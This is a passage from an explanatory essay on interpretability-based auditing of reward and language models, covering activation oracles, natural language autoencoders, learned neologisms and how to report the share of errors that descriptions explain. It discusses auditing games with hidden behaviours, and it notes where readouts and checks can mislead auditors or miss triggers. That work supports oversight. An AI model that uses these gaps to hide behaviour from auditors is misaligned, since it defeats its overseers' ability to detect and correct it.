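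Training the readout model on the invented facts improved its answers, but it also gave correct answers about a model that had never learned those facts, scoring between 12% and 45% across six kinds of question. A readout can apparently output facts from its own training as if they came from the other model. Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

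This objection applies less to the secret word in the Taboo demonstration, because the suspect model learned it in training. Still, a conversation full of clues about trees may be enough to reveal the word. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that reconstructing the surrounding text can look like a true readout, which makes activation oracles hard to evaluate.

### Reconstructing activations from words

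The tool that helped agents in the auditing game is a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a few paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − reconstruction‖² / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

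The fraction of variance explained is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.8, so even a description several paragraphs long leaves out 20% to 40% of the variation in one activation. The missing part may not matter much to the model's behaviour, since variance does not measure importance.

They also checked whether the paragraphs contained information in a code that only the second model could decode. Paraphrasing the paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. In another test, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a readout about a planned rhyme. They then used the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to steer the model, which worked about half the time.

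Many individual claims are still false. The readouts sometimes include invented quotations or name a source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from summer 2026, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the output for recurring themes, and Anthropic tries to corroborate findings with other methods before trusting them.

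A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Before the main training, both language models learn from another model's guesses about what an activation might represent. The 2026 robustness study replaced these guesses with deliberately false ones for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Initial guesses | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
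| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The false guesses still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a decent reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the second model could learn. Whatever the reason, someone who saw only the FVE would have judged the two autoencoders almost equally good.

The autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the auditing game started as a copy of the model under study, which had already learned about the Oxford paper. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest that some of the relevant text may have come from the copy's knowledge rather than from the activation. A correct answer from either source would satisfy an auditor, but if no document ever described a reward model's bias, a copy of that model may have no such knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues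 also raise the possibility that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, is "unverbalizable" even when other methods can detect it.

### New words for model concepts

If ordinary words don't fit a model's concepts, an auditor could invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models conceptualize the world differently, and that new words would let people refer to a model's concepts without assuming that they match familiar ones. For example, a model's concept of a "good" answer may differ from ours in ways that are hard to notice when we use the same word for both.

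Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to express any concept if the description is long enough, but they argue that a paragraph is hard to combine with other ideas. For example, we can form "houseboat" because we have the word "house". They also cite earlier work in which four top grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, so experts can be taught concepts that are unfamiliar to them.

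Researchers create a new word by adding a token to a language model's vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. The training data are preference pairs whose prompts contain the new word and whose preferred answers show what it should mean. In one experiment, they had the language model Gemma score several of its own answers to each prompt, then trained a word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The word had a modest effect. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring when the prompt asked for them to be "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite.

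New words for human concepts had clearer effects. Gemma never met the test's length limits when the prompt used ordinary words, but often did when it used a new word. In a guessing game with the numbers 1 to 9, Gemma kept choosing 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses would find a random target only about 20% of the time. A new word for diversity made its guesses much more varied.

These experiments show that a model can use a new word, but they don't show that a person can understand it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) therefore asked the model what its new words meant. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's explanation and measured how much of the effect remained. The scores below show how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each prompt closed.

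| Concept | New word | Long explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A long explanation preserved most of the effect on average, but a single synonym lost most of it. A person can easily describe the frequent use of "like", so this concept scored low because the explanation was poor, not because the concept is hard to put into words.

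The model proposed "lack" as one synonym for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most people wouldn't guess that "lack" means "brief". If an auditor checks descriptions only by having a language model apply them, a phrase could pass the check and still mislead the report's readers.

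The researchers created all seven concepts from ordinary written instructions. In a separate experiment, they trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability, a property similar to Fein and colleagues' measure of model style. The word gave some control over this property, while examples in the prompt generally did not. An auditor could try the same method on answers that a reward model scores too highly, but these experiments don't test that.

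### What words make possible

An unnamed cluster of errors can show that a reward model is unreliable somewhere, but somebody still has to decide whether its behaviour there is wrong. To debate that, people need a description of what the model is rewarding, such as advice to see a mental health professional, rather than just a region of an embedding.

A description also lets auditors test for a failure on new cases. Anthropic's auditing project included an agent that receives a written description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The unsuccessful runs mostly involved subtle or rare behaviours.

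Natural language descriptions can also help find the cause of a failure. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Readouts from the natural language autoencoder repeatedly contained references to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers untranslated, and they found examples of this. Because the researchers could check their hypothesis against the data, the readouts could be useful without being right in every detail.

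### Stating what the descriptions cover

An audit can report what share of the observed errors its descriptions account for. Suppose a reward model makes 2,000 errors on 10,000 preference pairs, and the auditor has confirmed several descriptions on separate data. Together, the descriptions cover 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by a confirmed description | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
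| All others | 9,000 | 1,550 | 17.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The covered pairs contain 22.5% of the errors, but some of those would have occurred anyway. At the error rate found elsewhere, 1,000 pairs would contain about 172 errors. The excess is

450 − 1,000 × (1,550 / 9,000) ≈ 278

which is about 14% of all errors. If the pairs are independent, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 12% to 16%. A pair that fits two descriptions should count only once, or overlapping findings will inflate the total.

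The other 86% of errors includes noisy labels, close calls and small failures spread over many topics, as well as any coherent slices that the auditor missed. If a report gives only the list of descriptions, readers can't tell whether those descriptions explain 14% of the errors or 80%.

A broad description can make the coverage look better than it is. Suppose "the prompt has more than eight words" covers 9,000 pairs with 1,850 errors, while the other 1,000 pairs contain 150. At the other pairs' error rate of 15%, the covered pairs would have 1,350 errors. The excess is therefore 500 errors, or 25% of the total, although the error rate among the covered pairs is only 20.6%, compared with 20% overall. The audit should also report how many pairs the descriptions cover and the error rate among them.

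The calculation also covers only the pairs in the test set, so it misses biases like the one towards triple spacing. Results from counterfactual pairs belong in a separate part of the report, because nobody knows how often the edited answers would occur in practice.

### What can accompany the words

The simplest addition to each description is a set of examples, perhaps 30 randomly chosen pairs that fit it, including pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Readers can then see how the auditor interpreted a vague phrase, and the correctly ranked pairs keep them from mistaking a coherent set of errors for a group on which the model usually fails. Examples can also represent a slice that has no good description, although different readers may see different patterns in them.

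A trained slice classifier can identify which new pairs belong to such a slice. It might be a small network that takes the reward model's activations as input and predicts where errors are likely. Suppose that, on new data, a classifier selects 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the example, and these contain 1,200 of the 2,000 errors. The error rate among the remaining pairs is 11.4%, so the selected pairs contain about 857 more errors than they would at that rate, or 43% of all errors. The confirmed descriptions account for only 278, which suggests that the written findings still miss much of the predictable failure.

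The auditor can look for descriptions of the missing part by examining pairs that the classifier selects but the existing descriptions don't cover. Until those descriptions are found, a developer can use the classifier to send uncertain cases to a person or to collect more training data. The classifier needs regular testing because its accuracy may fall as the language model's answers change during training. An outside auditor without access to activations would have to use text embeddings instead, which may miss more.

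Some failures are best reported as measurements. A table of correlations between reward scores and the styles of ten language models is more informative than "favours a certain tone". The auditor should publish the code and models needed to compute the correlations. The auditor can still explain the consequence in plain language, for example that a developer who uses this reward model to compare language models may favour some of them for their style.

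Finally, the auditor can draw a random sample from the 1,550 errors that no description covers and have several people examine it. Choosing the most extreme errors instead would misrepresent the rest. If 45 of 100 sampled errors have labels that people agree on but fit no known pattern, the 1,550 probably include about 700 such errors (roughly 550 to 850).

A sample of 100 unexplained errors has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that makes up 3% of those errors. The chance of including three or more is 58%, and people may need at least that many to notice what the examples have in common. Publishing the sample would let other people, and later language models, look for patterns that the first auditor missed.
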